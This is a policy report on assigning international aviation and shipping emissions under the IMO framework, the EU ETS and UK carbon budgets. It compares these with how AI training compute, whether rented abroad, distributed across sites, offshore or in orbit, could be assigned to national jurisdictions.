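The committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026. It had reserved the last day for resuming the adjourned session, the only one that could adopt the framework, because the amendments had been circulated for adoption there. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that on the first morning the IMO gave that day to the committee's regular session instead, which ruled out a vote that week.

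The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision, saying that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification, which governments would have to do together. Supporters also had a practical reason to wait, because losing a vote could have ended the framework.

The committee approved an outline by the chair of its greenhouse gas working group as the basis for a new legal text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that a single target curve would at first replace the two targets and later split into two. The outline gives neither the date of the split nor the new percentages, so the reductions for 2028 to 2035 are undecided again.

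If the single curve followed the old base target, the ship in the example would owe $570,100 for its first year at a price of $380 a tonne, or about $150,000 at $100 a tonne. Under the framework it would have owed more than $1 million. These figures are illustrative, because governments have agreed on neither the curve nor the price. One idea in the talks was to set weaker targets until 2040 and stronger ones afterwards, according to MarineLink's *Global Shipping Carbon Price Deal Unlikely as IMO Deadlock Persists* (2026). That would be hard to reconcile with the strategy's aim of a 70% cut by 2040.

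The outline also includes the option to invest instead of paying, based on the proposal from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and others. A company whose ship missed its target could put money into projects that reduce shipping emissions, and might earn a return. Supporters see this as a way to fund cleaner shipping without an IMO-run fund. The EU, Kenya, the United Kingdom and Pacific countries fear it would weaken the incentive to cut emissions. If the owner in the example invested $1 million and later got it back with a profit, missing the target would have cost the company little or nothing. One delegate told Carbon Brief that owners would also choose the most profitable projects, leaving small islands until last.

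Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026) reports that the talks moved towards counting wind as a zero-emission energy source. This change is easier to defend than some others because ships with sails use less fuel. More than 100 large cargo ships already had sails, rotors or similar equipment by June 2026.

The new rules would enter into force in 2029, with the first compliance period starting on 1 January 2030, two years later than originally planned. Campaigners and the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warn that owners will meanwhile order more ships that will burn fossil fuels for decades. Dominguez replied that many new orders are for ships that can run on two kinds of fuel. These ships can switch fuels later, but their owners have little reason to while oil is cheaper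 and emissions are free. Biofuels made up only 1.2% of the fuel ships reported in 2025, though that was more than double the 2024 share.

Negotiations will resume in a working group from 31 March to 6 April 2027, and the committee will hold a one-day session on 8 April. Dominguez told delegates that the outline "is not agreed text", according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*, which reprints the IMO's closing statement. Tonga has complained that the outline merely delays the main disputes until the next session.

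If the committee approved a legal text on 8 April, the six months of circulation would end just before its next full session, on 11–14 October 2027. Adoption then would allow entry into force in February 2029. Adoption as late as August 2028 would still fit the new timetable, because the rule could enter into force before the end of 2029. Dominguez has said that the April talks will concern the new text, not the framework that governments approved in 2025. But that framework remains formally pending, and the adjourned session could resume on 15 October 2027 if the committee agrees.

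## Can a country or bloc count these emissions on its own?

The EU and the UK have both decided to count these emissions, in different ways. The EU makes airlines and shipping companies pay for emissions on some international journeys, although those emissions remain memo items in its members' inventories. The UK has included its share of international aviation and shipping in its legal limits on national emissions from 2033. Neither needed permission from ICAO or the IMO. But the EU had to exempt long-haul flights in the same year it first included them, because other governments objected.

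### Flights in the European carbon market

The EU's emissions trading system (ETS) caps the total emissions of power stations, factories and other covered sources. Regulators issue allowances up to the cap, and a company must surrender one for every tonne of CO2 it emits. Companies can trade allowances, so cuts tend to happen where they are cheapest.

A 2008 law added aviation to the EU's emissions trading system. From 1 January 2012 it covered every flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport, whatever the airline's nationality. Each airline had to work out its emissions from the fuel it burned and surrender allowances for the previous year's total. The flight from Frankfurt to Chicago would have required 158 allowances, and the return flight about as many.

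American airlines and their trade association challenged the law in a British court because they objected to paying the EU for emissions over the Atlantic and over other countries. The British court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2011), which ruled against them in December 2011 (case C-366/10).

The court first decided which international rules it could apply. It did not test the law against the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, because the EU is not a party to it. It also set aside Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol, because the duty to pursue limits through ICAO was too imprecise for an airline to rely on. The article's vague wording, which had let governments delay, therefore did not prevent the EU from acting alone.

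Three principles of customary law remained: states are sovereign over their own airspace, no state can claim the high seas, and aircraft may fly freely over the high seas. The airlines also relied on a fourth, that an aircraft over the high seas is subject only to the jurisdiction of the state where it is registered. The court accepted such a rule for ships but found too little evidence that it extends to aircraft.

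The court then based the EU's jurisdiction on where the aircraft lands. An aircraft at Frankfurt airport is on German territory, where the EU has full jurisdiction over its operator. Operators owe no allowances for flights that only cross European airspace. Emissions over the ocean are used only to calculate how many allowances an operator owes once it has chosen to use an EU airport. In the court's view, the EU may attach environmental conditions to that choice, even if some of the pollution begins elsewhere.

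The main dispute is whether charging for emissions over the Atlantic differs from regulating them there. There is little economic difference, since the airline's bill rises with every tonne burned over the ocean. The court's legal distinction is still reasonable, because the EU enforces the rule only at its own airports and an airline can avoid it by not flying there. But the aircraft is also on the ground in Chicago, so the United States could use the same argument to charge for the same 158 tonnes. The ruling allows the EU to count the whole flight but does not settle how two governments should divide the emissions.

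The airlines also argued that the scheme was a fuel tax, which the Open Skies Agreement between the EU and the United States forbids. The Court of Justice disagreed, because the cost of a tonne of fuel depended on the market price of allowances and on how many an airline had received free. An airline with 130 free allowances would have to buy 28 more for the Chicago flight, while one with 170 could sell 12. The point about free allowances is weaker today, because the EU stopped giving airlines ordinary free allowances in 2026. Every tonne now has a cost, although that cost still varies with the market price.

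### The retreat of 2012

The dispute continued after the ruling. *Air Transport Association of America V. Secretary of State* (2017), a scholarly note on the case, links it to a major international trade conflict. According to an industry letter published by Avionews, retaliation by other countries put billions of euros of European aircraft sales at risk. The US Congress also passed a law to keep American airlines out of the scheme.

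The EU responded by "stopping the clock", which meant exempting flights to and from distant countries. According to Euronews (2026), this was officially to give ICAO time to develop a global measure. The ETS now covers flights within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and departures from there to the UK and Switzerland, so the flight from Frankfurt to Chicago needs no allowances. Transport & Environment's *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport* estimates that over half of the EU's aviation emissions have escaped the carbon price.

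CORSIA was the kind of measure the EU had said it was waiting for. The threat of European action may have encouraged ICAO to agree on it, but the timing alone is not enough to establish this. The exemption is still in place ten years after ICAO adopted CORSIA.

### The proposal to reach 5,000 kilometres

The exemption expires at the end of 2026. In July the European Commission proposed a partial extension of the ETS instead of returning to the original scope. Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that coverage would stay the same in 2027 and 2028, then expand from 2029 to 2032 to include departures from the European Economic Area to airports within 5,000 km of Frankfurt. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) adds that business jets would pay on all flights in and out, regardless of distance.

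The circle includes Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the large hubs of the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, India, Brazil or Japan, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. Airlines would pay for emissions from a Paris to Dubai flight but not from a Paris to New York flight. There is no environmental reason for this difference, since the New York flight is longer and emits more. *EU expands aviation carbon market as doubts grow over global emissions rules* (De Briant, 2026) reports that the Commission limited the scope to avoid another backlash from the United States and China.

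The change would be modest. AeroXplorer's *EU ETS Aviation Could Expand in 2029* estimates that the proposal would add roughly 19 million tonnes of CO2 to the 64 million already covered. That would be an increase of about 30%, though the estimate comes from a trade site.

The proposal would also change the competition between hubs. At present, if a traveller from Lyon to Singapore changes planes in Paris, the airline needs allowances for the first flight. If the traveller changes in Dubai, neither flight needs them. The proposal would require allowances for the flight from Lyon to Dubai but still exempt a direct flight from Paris to Singapore, so it would then favour direct flights over connections through the Gulf.

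To avoid charging airlines twice, the Commission would deduct what they pay under CORSIA. The deduction would be small, because CORSIA costs roughly $3 per tonne emitted, given the 2024 growth factor and credits at about $20. At an assumed price of €70 per allowance, the ETS costs more than twenty times as much. The Commission would review CORSIA in 2032. If CORSIA was working well, the EU would return to roughly its present coverage. Otherwise, the Commission might propose covering all departures.

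ICAO objected within days that the EU's carbon pricing plan "would undermine the only globally harmonized measure" for aviation emissions (Lecca, 2026, *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*). Middle Eastern governments challenged the plan at an ICAO meeting in Montreal in November (Lampert, 2026, *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency*). *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan* (Corry, 2026) names Saudi Arabia as the leading opponent, with support from Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt. Transport & Environment accepts the plan as a first step but wants it to cover all departures from 2028.

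The EU institutions aim to agree on the review in the first quarter of 2027, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Unless they extend the exemption separately, the original scope, which includes flights to and from the United States, will return in law on 1 January 2027. A short gap might have little practical effect, because airlines surrender allowances only after the year ends, but it would give opponents a reason to revive their threats.

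### Half of each voyage

The EU added ships to its emissions trading system (ETS) in January 2024. Ships above 5,000 gross tonnage must cover all their emissions on voyages between EU ports and half on voyages between an EU port and one elsewhere. DredgeWire's *ESPO calls for urgent review of maritime ETS* (2026) describes this rule in a report on a complaint from the European Sea Ports Organisation (ESPO). Because the EU counts only half, the country at the other end could apply the same rule without charging for the same emissions twice.

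The EU phased in the cost by requiring companies to surrender allowances for 40% of the counted emissions for 2024, 70% for 2025 and 100% for 2026. For a voyage from outside the EU, that meant 20%, then 35%, then 50% of the voyage's total emissions.

The ship that carries goods from China to the Netherlands emits 6,228 tonnes of CO2. For a voyage in 2026, its operator would owe:

6,228 tonnes × 50% = 3,114 allowances

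3,114 × €70 = €217,980

The ship's Greek owner, Liberian flag and Singaporean fuel do not change the amount. If the ship then sailed from Rotterdam to Hamburg, all the emissions from that voyage would count.

### Avoiding the charge by changing ports

Suppose the ship stops at Tanger Med, a large container port in Morocco, and burns a tenth of its fuel after that. If the stop started a new voyage, only half of that last tenth would count:

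6,228 tonnes × 10% × 50% = 311 allowances

311 × €70 = €21,770

Stopping in Morocco would save a ship about €196,000. Based on Faber and Rensma's estimate of the cost of a ship's time, a detour made only to avoid the charge might cost more than it saves. A ship that already had cargo to unload there would save the money at almost no extra cost.

EU law therefore disregards container ships' stops at certain nearby ports. A port qualifies only if it is within 300 nautical miles of an EU port and more than 65% of its container traffic is transhipment (containers moved from one ship to another). ENGINE's *Extend ETS reach to 600 nautical miles to curb carbon tax evasion* reports that the Commission has identified two such ports, Tanger Med and Egypt's East Port Said. With Tanger Med on the list, the voyage still begins in China and the operator still owes 3,114 allowances. Maritime Professional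 reports ESPO's objection that other ports are building transhipment capacity but have not yet reached the 65% threshold. Transport & Environment has proposed extending the distance to 600 nautical miles.

A longer list or a wider radius would not fully solve the problem, because the rule applies to each ship's voyage rather than the cargo's whole journey. A large ship from Asia could unload its containers at Tanger Med and continue to America without entering an EU port. A second ship could take the containers to Rotterdam. Its operator would owe allowances for that voyage, but nobody would owe any for the voyage from Asia.

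Cargo that is not going to Europe is even easier to move out of the EU's count. If containers travelling from Asia to West Africa change ships at Algeciras in Spain, the EU counts half the emissions from the voyages in and out. It counts none if they change ships at Tanger Med, across the strait in Morocco, provided neither ship visits the EU. The rule that disregards stops at Tanger Med makes no difference here, because it only affects voyages to or from EU ports.

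The evidence of avoidance is strongest for this traffic. Puertos del Estado (2026), the Spanish state ports body, found that transhipment between two regions outside Europe had fallen by 51% at EU hubs in the western Mediterranean since 2023, while it had risen by 5% at Tanger Med. European ports had also lost a 5% share of a growing Mediterranean transhipment market.

Broader studies found less evidence of evasion. A Commission report of March 2025 found no significant evidence of it and no general relocation of transhipment, according to Agence Europe's *Extension of Emissions Trading System to maritime sector shows no significant evidence*. Oeko-Institut's *Economic study for an assessment of potential carbon leakage* combined interviews, data on shipping connections and case studies, and concluded that current evidence did not demonstrate leakage. *No room for evasion*, by Transport &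 Environment, which supports the charge, found no systemic pattern of evasion.

These findings can all be correct, since a few hubs can lose business without much effect on overall European trade. The Commission's report also came early, when operators had paid for only a fifth of their emissions on voyages into and out of the EU. But the Spanish figures don't prove that the charge caused the decline. Attacks on ships in the Red Sea began sending traffic around Africa shortly before the charge started, and Spanish ports have an interest in weaker rules. Some transhipment has probably moved elsewhere, but it is unclear how much.

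The July proposal would strengthen the safeguards for container ships and extend the charge to several types of ship between 400 and 5,000 gross tonnage. It would also require a review if the IMO agreed a global measure such as the Net-Zero Framework, so that companies would not pay twice.

### Why departure and arrival became workable

Both EU schemes assign emissions by where each journey starts and ends, an option that the UNFCCC secretariat had marked as "less practical" in 1996. To do business in the EU, airlines and shipping companies must report their own fuel use for each journey and have it independently verified, so the EU doesn't rely on governments to share data.

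The 2008 aviation law calculated emissions from actual fuel consumption wherever possible. For ships, the EU adopted a separate monitoring law in 2015, nine years before it began charging for their emissions. Because the charge depends on measured fuel use, ships can reduce it by slowing down.

The EU therefore did not need a global inventory or other governments' cooperation to count emissions this way. But it cannot directly observe journeys that don't touch its ports, so it cannot easily measure how much traffic has moved away.

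### The UK's carbon budgets

A UK carbon budget limits the country's total emissions over five years. Under section 30 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, emissions from international aviation and shipping do not count towards these budgets unless a minister makes regulations to include them. For the first five budgets, which run to 2032, governments left these emissions out but set tighter limits on other emissions to leave room for them.

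The UK government laid regulations before Parliament in April 2026 to include the UK's share of international aviation and shipping emissions in its carbon budgets from the sixth (2033–2037) onwards, and in the 2050 net-zero target. Both Houses debated them in June. The regulations are now law, and TSO's *Daily List no. 127* (2026), a list of official publications, records them as Statutory Instrument 727 of 2026.

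The regulations do not specify how to calculate the UK's share. The inventory currently uses fuel sales and, according to the UK government's *Carbon budget and growth delivery plan* (2025), counts refuelling at UK airports and ports by both British and foreign operators. For planning, the government models aviation emissions from flights that depart from UK airports and is moving to estimating shipping emissions from ships' activity. The UK thus started with the method that had the best data and is moving towards one based on journeys.

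The choice of rule matters more for ships than for aircraft. If the example voyage ended at Felixstowe in England, a fuel-sale rule would assign the UK nothing, because the ship refuelled in Singapore. A rule that assigned half of each voyage's emissions to the country of arrival would assign the UK 3,114 tonnes.

Opponents in the House of Lords complained that ministers were legislating before choosing a method. Hansard's *Climate Change Act 2008 (International Aviation and International Shipping) Regulations 2026* (2026), the official record of the debate, records the minister's reply that choosing one now could leave the UK with outdated rules by 2033. The government will choose the method before it publishes the first annual statement for the sixth carbon budget. The risk of outdated rules is a fair reason to wait, but waiting also leaves a future minister free to choose a method that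 makes the budget easier to meet.

The minister also told the Lords that the change would not make the UK's targets stricter or impose new requirements on aviation or shipping. It would let the government offset slower progress in one sector with faster progress in another. For example, if aviation cut its emissions faster than expected, other sectors could cut less.

The budgets still seem likely to become hard to meet without cuts in these sectors. The UK's share of emissions from international aviation and shipping was 39.5 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2023. The sixth budget allows the whole country an average of 193 million tonnes a year, so emissions at that level would take up 20% of it. The seventh budget allows 535 million tonnes over 2038–2042, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). That averages 107 million tonnes a year, and the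 same emissions would take up 37% of it.

The UK government intends to subtract CORSIA offset credits that UK airlines buy for flights leaving the UK from the emissions counted in its budget, if the credits meet its quality standards. This subtraction is missing elsewhere, and would be possible in the UK because the flights' emissions would be in a national budget. But the UK could then meet its budget while its aviation emissions stayed the same.

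The UK's Paris Agreement pledges for 2030 and 2035 still exclude emissions from international aviation and shipping. UK law will cover these emissions, but the UK will continue to report them to the UNFCCC as memo items.

### Do emissions inside national totals fall faster?

If governments act on emissions because they count toward a national total, emissions from domestic flights should have grown less since 1990 than those from international flights, and in the UK they have. The UK's international aviation emissions rose from about 16 million tonnes of CO2 in 1990 to about 37 million in 2019, the last year before the pandemic, according to the national inventory. Domestic flights emitted between one and two million tonnes in each of those years.

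The UK government puts its base-year emissions, mostly for 1990, at 813 million tonnes without international aviation and shipping and 837 million with them, which implies 24 million tonnes for the two sectors.

| UK emissions, million tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Base year | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the national total | 813 | 385 | −53% |
| International aviation and shipping | 24 | 39.5 | +65% |

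Neither comparison shows that the accounting caused the difference. Domestic flights in a small country compete with trains and cars, while a traveller from London to New York has no practical alternative to flying. Cheap flights to the rest of Europe and growing foreign tourism also increased international traffic more than domestic traffic. The fall in the national total is a poor benchmark too, because electricity generation can switch from coal to gas or wind, while airlines have no comparable substitute at a similar price. The European Commission reports that EU emissions from electricity and heat have fallen by 58% since 1990.

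The United States might be a better comparison, since it has a huge domestic market and little competition from rail. But Van Velzen and Wit give two figures for its international flights around 1990 that differ by a factor of more than two, so a growth rate calculated from either would be unreliable.

National totals exclude emissions from flights between EU countries, but the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) has covered them since 2012. Emissions from domestic flights within EU countries are included in both the national totals and the ETS. A government can therefore limit emissions without assigning them to a country, and assigning them does not by itself limit the sector's emissions. Even under the ETS, airlines can emit more if they buy allowances from power stations or factories that emit less. Because the cap applies to the combined total, the trend in aviation emissions alone is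 weak evidence of whether the cap works.

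## Which AI training compute lacks a clear national home?

Very little AI training compute lacks a clear national home, because almost every AI chip stands in a building on some country's territory, where at least one government can inspect it or cut off its power. Three kinds are harder to assign to one country. The first is compute rented across borders, which companies already do on a large scale. The second is a single training run split between countries. Developers already split runs between sites, but no leading developer has disclosed one that crossed a border. The third is data centres at sea, in orbit or under another state's law, which are mostly experiments, backup stores or plans.

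### Chips rented in a third country

A well-documented case is the British cloud company Nscale's data centre in Glomfjord, a village in northern Norway. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a $105 million loan for 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips there. The loan agreement names a customer in Singapore called Spring. The Financial Times has reported that Spring belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, though neither the agreement nor Nscale's prospectus mentions ByteDance. If the newspaper is right, a Chinese developer rented American chips in Norway from a British company, through a subsidiary in Singapore.

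The cluster is large enough to matter for a training-compute cap. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

2,304 chips × 2.25 × 10^15 × 40% × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about a sixth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. A cloud contract doesn't show whether the customer trains new models or runs finished ones, so some or all of this capacity may have served ByteDance's users rather than trained models.

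There is better evidence of training in South-East Asia. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times report, cites two people with direct knowledge who said Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in the region. Chinese companies typically lease data centres there from non-Chinese owners. DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the American export bans.

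According to that report, Chinese companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so they have to adapt a model to a Chinese client's data in China. A company could therefore do the main training in Malaysia and the later training in China. This complicates any count by location, because the compute behind one model would be in two countries even though each stage used a single site.

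Demand for foreign capacity was still strong last month. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia chips abroad because they expected Washington to restrict the practice, which it did within days.

### Who may regulate rented chips?

International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory, which gives Norway a claim over the chips in Glomfjord. A state may also regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies, so the United Kingdom has a claim over Nscale, Singapore over Spring, and China over ByteDance. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such claims can overlap and do not guarantee control. Control depends on a government's power to enforce its rules, on companies' cooperation and on agreements between states.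 Norway has an advantage because a state may not send officers to enforce its law in another country without that country's consent. The British government could fine Nscale in London, but it would need Norway's permission to inspect the chips.

The United States has a further claim because the chips are American technology. Until last month it used this claim to control chip shipments but not chip rentals. Its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

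A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exception. It is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by working remotely through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

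"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. A B200 scores about 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, so roughly 333 of them reach the threshold. The 2,304 chips in Glomfjord score about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports. If Spring belongs to ByteDance and still rents the chips, Nscale would seem to need a licence.

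The rule depends on both the nationality of the customer's ultimate parent and the location of the chips. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

American companies also run much of the world's computing outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues compiled public data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 other countries. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56%. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of investment across all projects.

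Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Combining the two figures gives a rough estimate of the American government's reach:

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

On this estimate, the United States could claim about three-quarters of the world's capacity, either because it is on US territory or because its operator is American. Host states could also claim about 22 percentage points of that capacity. The calculation uses investment as a measure of capacity and counts planned projects along with working ones. The data end in 2024, and more than a third of the investment had no identified operator, so the true share could be higher if some of those operators are American. The estimate is still good evidence that overlapping claims are common.

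### One training run at several sites

In ordinary training, all the chips work on one version of the model. After each batch of data, they calculate how to change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), combine their results and update the weights. They repeat this many thousands of times in a run. Developers put the chips in one building because the chips have to share their results quickly each time.

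Distributed training reduces the number of exchanges between sites. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, is the best-known example. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) describes the sites as "islands", each with its own copy of the model. An island trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps before it exchanges updates with the others. In its simplest form, the exchange averages the changes:

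new weight = old weight + average of the changes at each site

Suppose a weight starts at 0.500. After 500 steps, a site in Norway has moved it to 0.520 and one in Sweden to 0.540. The changes of 0.020 and 0.040 average 0.030, so both sites continue from 0.530. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' changes into the next one.

Sending updates less often greatly reduces the bandwidth that training needs. For a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights, a full update is 1,600 gigabits. If each training step lasts five seconds, sending an update after every step requires 320 gigabits per second. Sending one every 500 steps requires an average of 0.64 gigabits per second, which an ordinary commercial internet connection can carry.

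*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives more detailed estimates that support this, for a model with 5 billion weights trained at two data centres with steps of one second. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time, the conventional method needs 198 gigabits per second between the sites. A newer version of DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second. If the sites also compress their updates to four bits per number, it needs 0.84, which is 236 times less than the conventional method.

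According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this version trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model did as well on standard language tests as one trained in a single data centre. All four regions were in one country, so the run raised no question about which country its compute should be assigned to.

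Smaller groups have crossed borders. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research trained models with around 10 billion weights on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The models did worse on tests than others of their size, although the developers had mainly wanted to show that such training was possible. Prime Intellect's model, INTELLECT-1, learned from about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token:

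6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 1,700 times larger. Participants trained Covenant-72B over the internet and released it in March 2026. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, still only about 1/200 of 10^26.

Leading developers have also used more than one site for a single training run. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, but the distances between the data centres are not public. No frontier run is publicly known to have crossed a border, but developers seldom disclose where they train, so this is weak evidence that none has.

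Developers split training runs across several sites mainly to get enough electricity. By 2025 the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts, which is hard to obtain in one place. An American developer can connect sites in several states through unused fibre-optic cable, without dealing with a second government. Developers in smaller countries may have fewer domestic options. Splitting a run takes extra computing, but this is unlikely to stop them. Simulations in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* suggest that the extra amount is trivial unless the run uses many clusters with little memory and slow connections. Nobody has published the actual amount for a frontier run.

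Each host state has a territorial claim over the part of a distributed run that takes place there. The developer's home state has a claim over the company that coordinates the run. The new American export rule applies the 12 million threshold to the combined computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked into a single system.

Kryś and colleagues separate distributed training, where one organisation is in charge, from decentralised training, where volunteers or companies contribute chips without a central coordinator. Decentralised training is harder to assign to a country because no single company is responsible for the whole run. Each chip still has a location and usually an owner, so governments could count the compute chip by chip. But no training system had become fully decentralised by July 2025, and the start-ups that organised the early runs have nationalities.

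### At sea

The best-known offshore AI project, the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, was probably never built. A company called Del Complex announced it in October 2023 as a barge in international waters that would carry more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and count as its own sovereign state. Del Complex was an art project, and no evidence has emerged that anyone built the barge.

Its legal claim was also wrong. Under the law of the sea, no state can claim the high seas, and a platform placed there does not count as an island or a country. A ship on the high seas is normally subject only to its flag state. A ship without a flag has no state to protect it, and other countries' warships may board it to check its nationality.

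The floating and underwater data centres built so far have been close to land. Nautilus Data Technologies opened one on a barge in the port of Stockton, California, in 2021. Microsoft sank 864 servers off the Orkney Islands in 2018, raised them two years later and has since ended the project. A Chinese company began operating servers on the seabed off Hainan in 2023. These sites are in ports or in the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, so the coastal state has jurisdiction as it would on land.

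Larger floating data centres are still only plans, as far as public announcements show. In October 2025 OpenAI and Samsung said they would explore building some together, and the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines has an agreement to convert a ship into one. If such a ship were moored in a port, the port's government would have the strongest claim over it, whatever flag it flew. Beyond the territorial sea, out to 200 nautical miles, the coastal state also has jurisdiction over installations used for economic purposes. Only a ship running computations beyond that limit would resemble a container ship burning fuel on the high seas, with a flag state but no territorial state.

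### In orbit

AI computing already happens in orbit, but on a small scale. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and used the chip to train a tiny language model on Shakespeare's works. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% of that speed it would complete about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take the chip nearly 8,000 years.

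A Chinese group launched twelve computing satellites in May 2025, mainly to process data in space. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Power is a serious obstacle to training in orbit. The International Space Station's solar arrays supply about 100 kilowatts, and a 100-megawatt training run would need about a thousand times as much.

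Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it. Article VI makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space, which they must authorise and supervise. Only a launching state may register an object. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, they must agree on which one registers the object.

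This gives a satellite a closer tie to its registry than many ships have. Liberia can register a ship that was built in Korea, belongs to a Greek company and never visits Liberia. A state that played no part in a satellite's launch cannot register the satellite. Starcloud's satellite is easy to assign because an American company built it and launched it from Florida on an American rocket. A training run on satellites from several registries would be harder to assign, for the same reason that a run in several countries on land is.

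### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that holds a state's data in another country under special legal protection. In 2017, Estonia agreed to set one up in Luxembourg so that its government could keep working if an attack or disaster destroyed its systems at home. Monaco later made a similar arrangement. Both are for government data and backups, not AI training.

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a broader proposal in April 2025. Its draft law would allow data centres on Saudi territory to operate under a foreign state's law, with Saudi consent. Saudi Arabia could then host a training cluster to which it had agreed not to apply some of its own rules.

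Even so, the site would remain on the host's territory. An ordinary embassy is also on the host's territory, although the host's police may not enter without permission. Luxembourg kept the land but accepted limits on what its officials may do with Estonia's servers. How much a host state can check in a data embassy therefore depends on its agreement with the other government. An agreement about protecting data would not necessarily settle which country's total the computing counts towards, so governments that adopted caps would have to add a rule for this.

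### Several possible homes

The table compares these cases with the voyage from China to the Netherlands. The split training run is hypothetical.

| Activity | Territory | Other states with a possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ship on the high seas | None | Liberia (flag), Greece (owner) |
| Chips in Glomfjord | Norway | United Kingdom (cloud company), Singapore (customer), China (customer's reported parent), United States (chip technology) |
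| American developer's run, split between Norway and Sweden | Norway and Sweden, for their own parts | United States (developer and perhaps chip technology) |
| Starcloud's satellite | None | United States (launch and operator) |
| Estonia's data embassy | Luxembourg | Estonia (agreement and ownership of the data) |

The ship has possible homes, including Liberia, which has jurisdiction over it on the high seas. But the high seas are outside any state's territory, and national accounts are usually based on territory. When governments could not agree on a special rule for ships, no ordinary rule could assign the fuel burned in mid-ocean.

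Nearly all AI compute has a clear national home. If governments adopted national caps but never agreed on how to treat rented chips, each could still count the data centres on its own soil. That would leave out satellites and ships on the high seas, which currently host almost no AI compute. The comparison with bunker fuel is therefore weakest on border crossing, the similarity that first suggests it.

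The danger with compute is that several countries could claim it. Norway might count the chips in Glomfjord because they are there, while China might count them because ByteDance rented them, and both totals would then include the same FLOP. Both could also omit it, as national totals have omitted bunker emissions for decades, but only if the host state gave up the simplest rule, which is to count the chips on its territory.

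### The comparison with electricity

Rented compute is more like electricity sold across a border, because the machinery is in one country and a customer in another pays for what it produces. Western European countries exchanged 136.9 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1993, equal to 7% of their generation, so climate negotiators had to decide which country should count the emissions. The UNFCCC secretariat addressed this question in the same 1996 paper that listed the eight options for bunker fuel.

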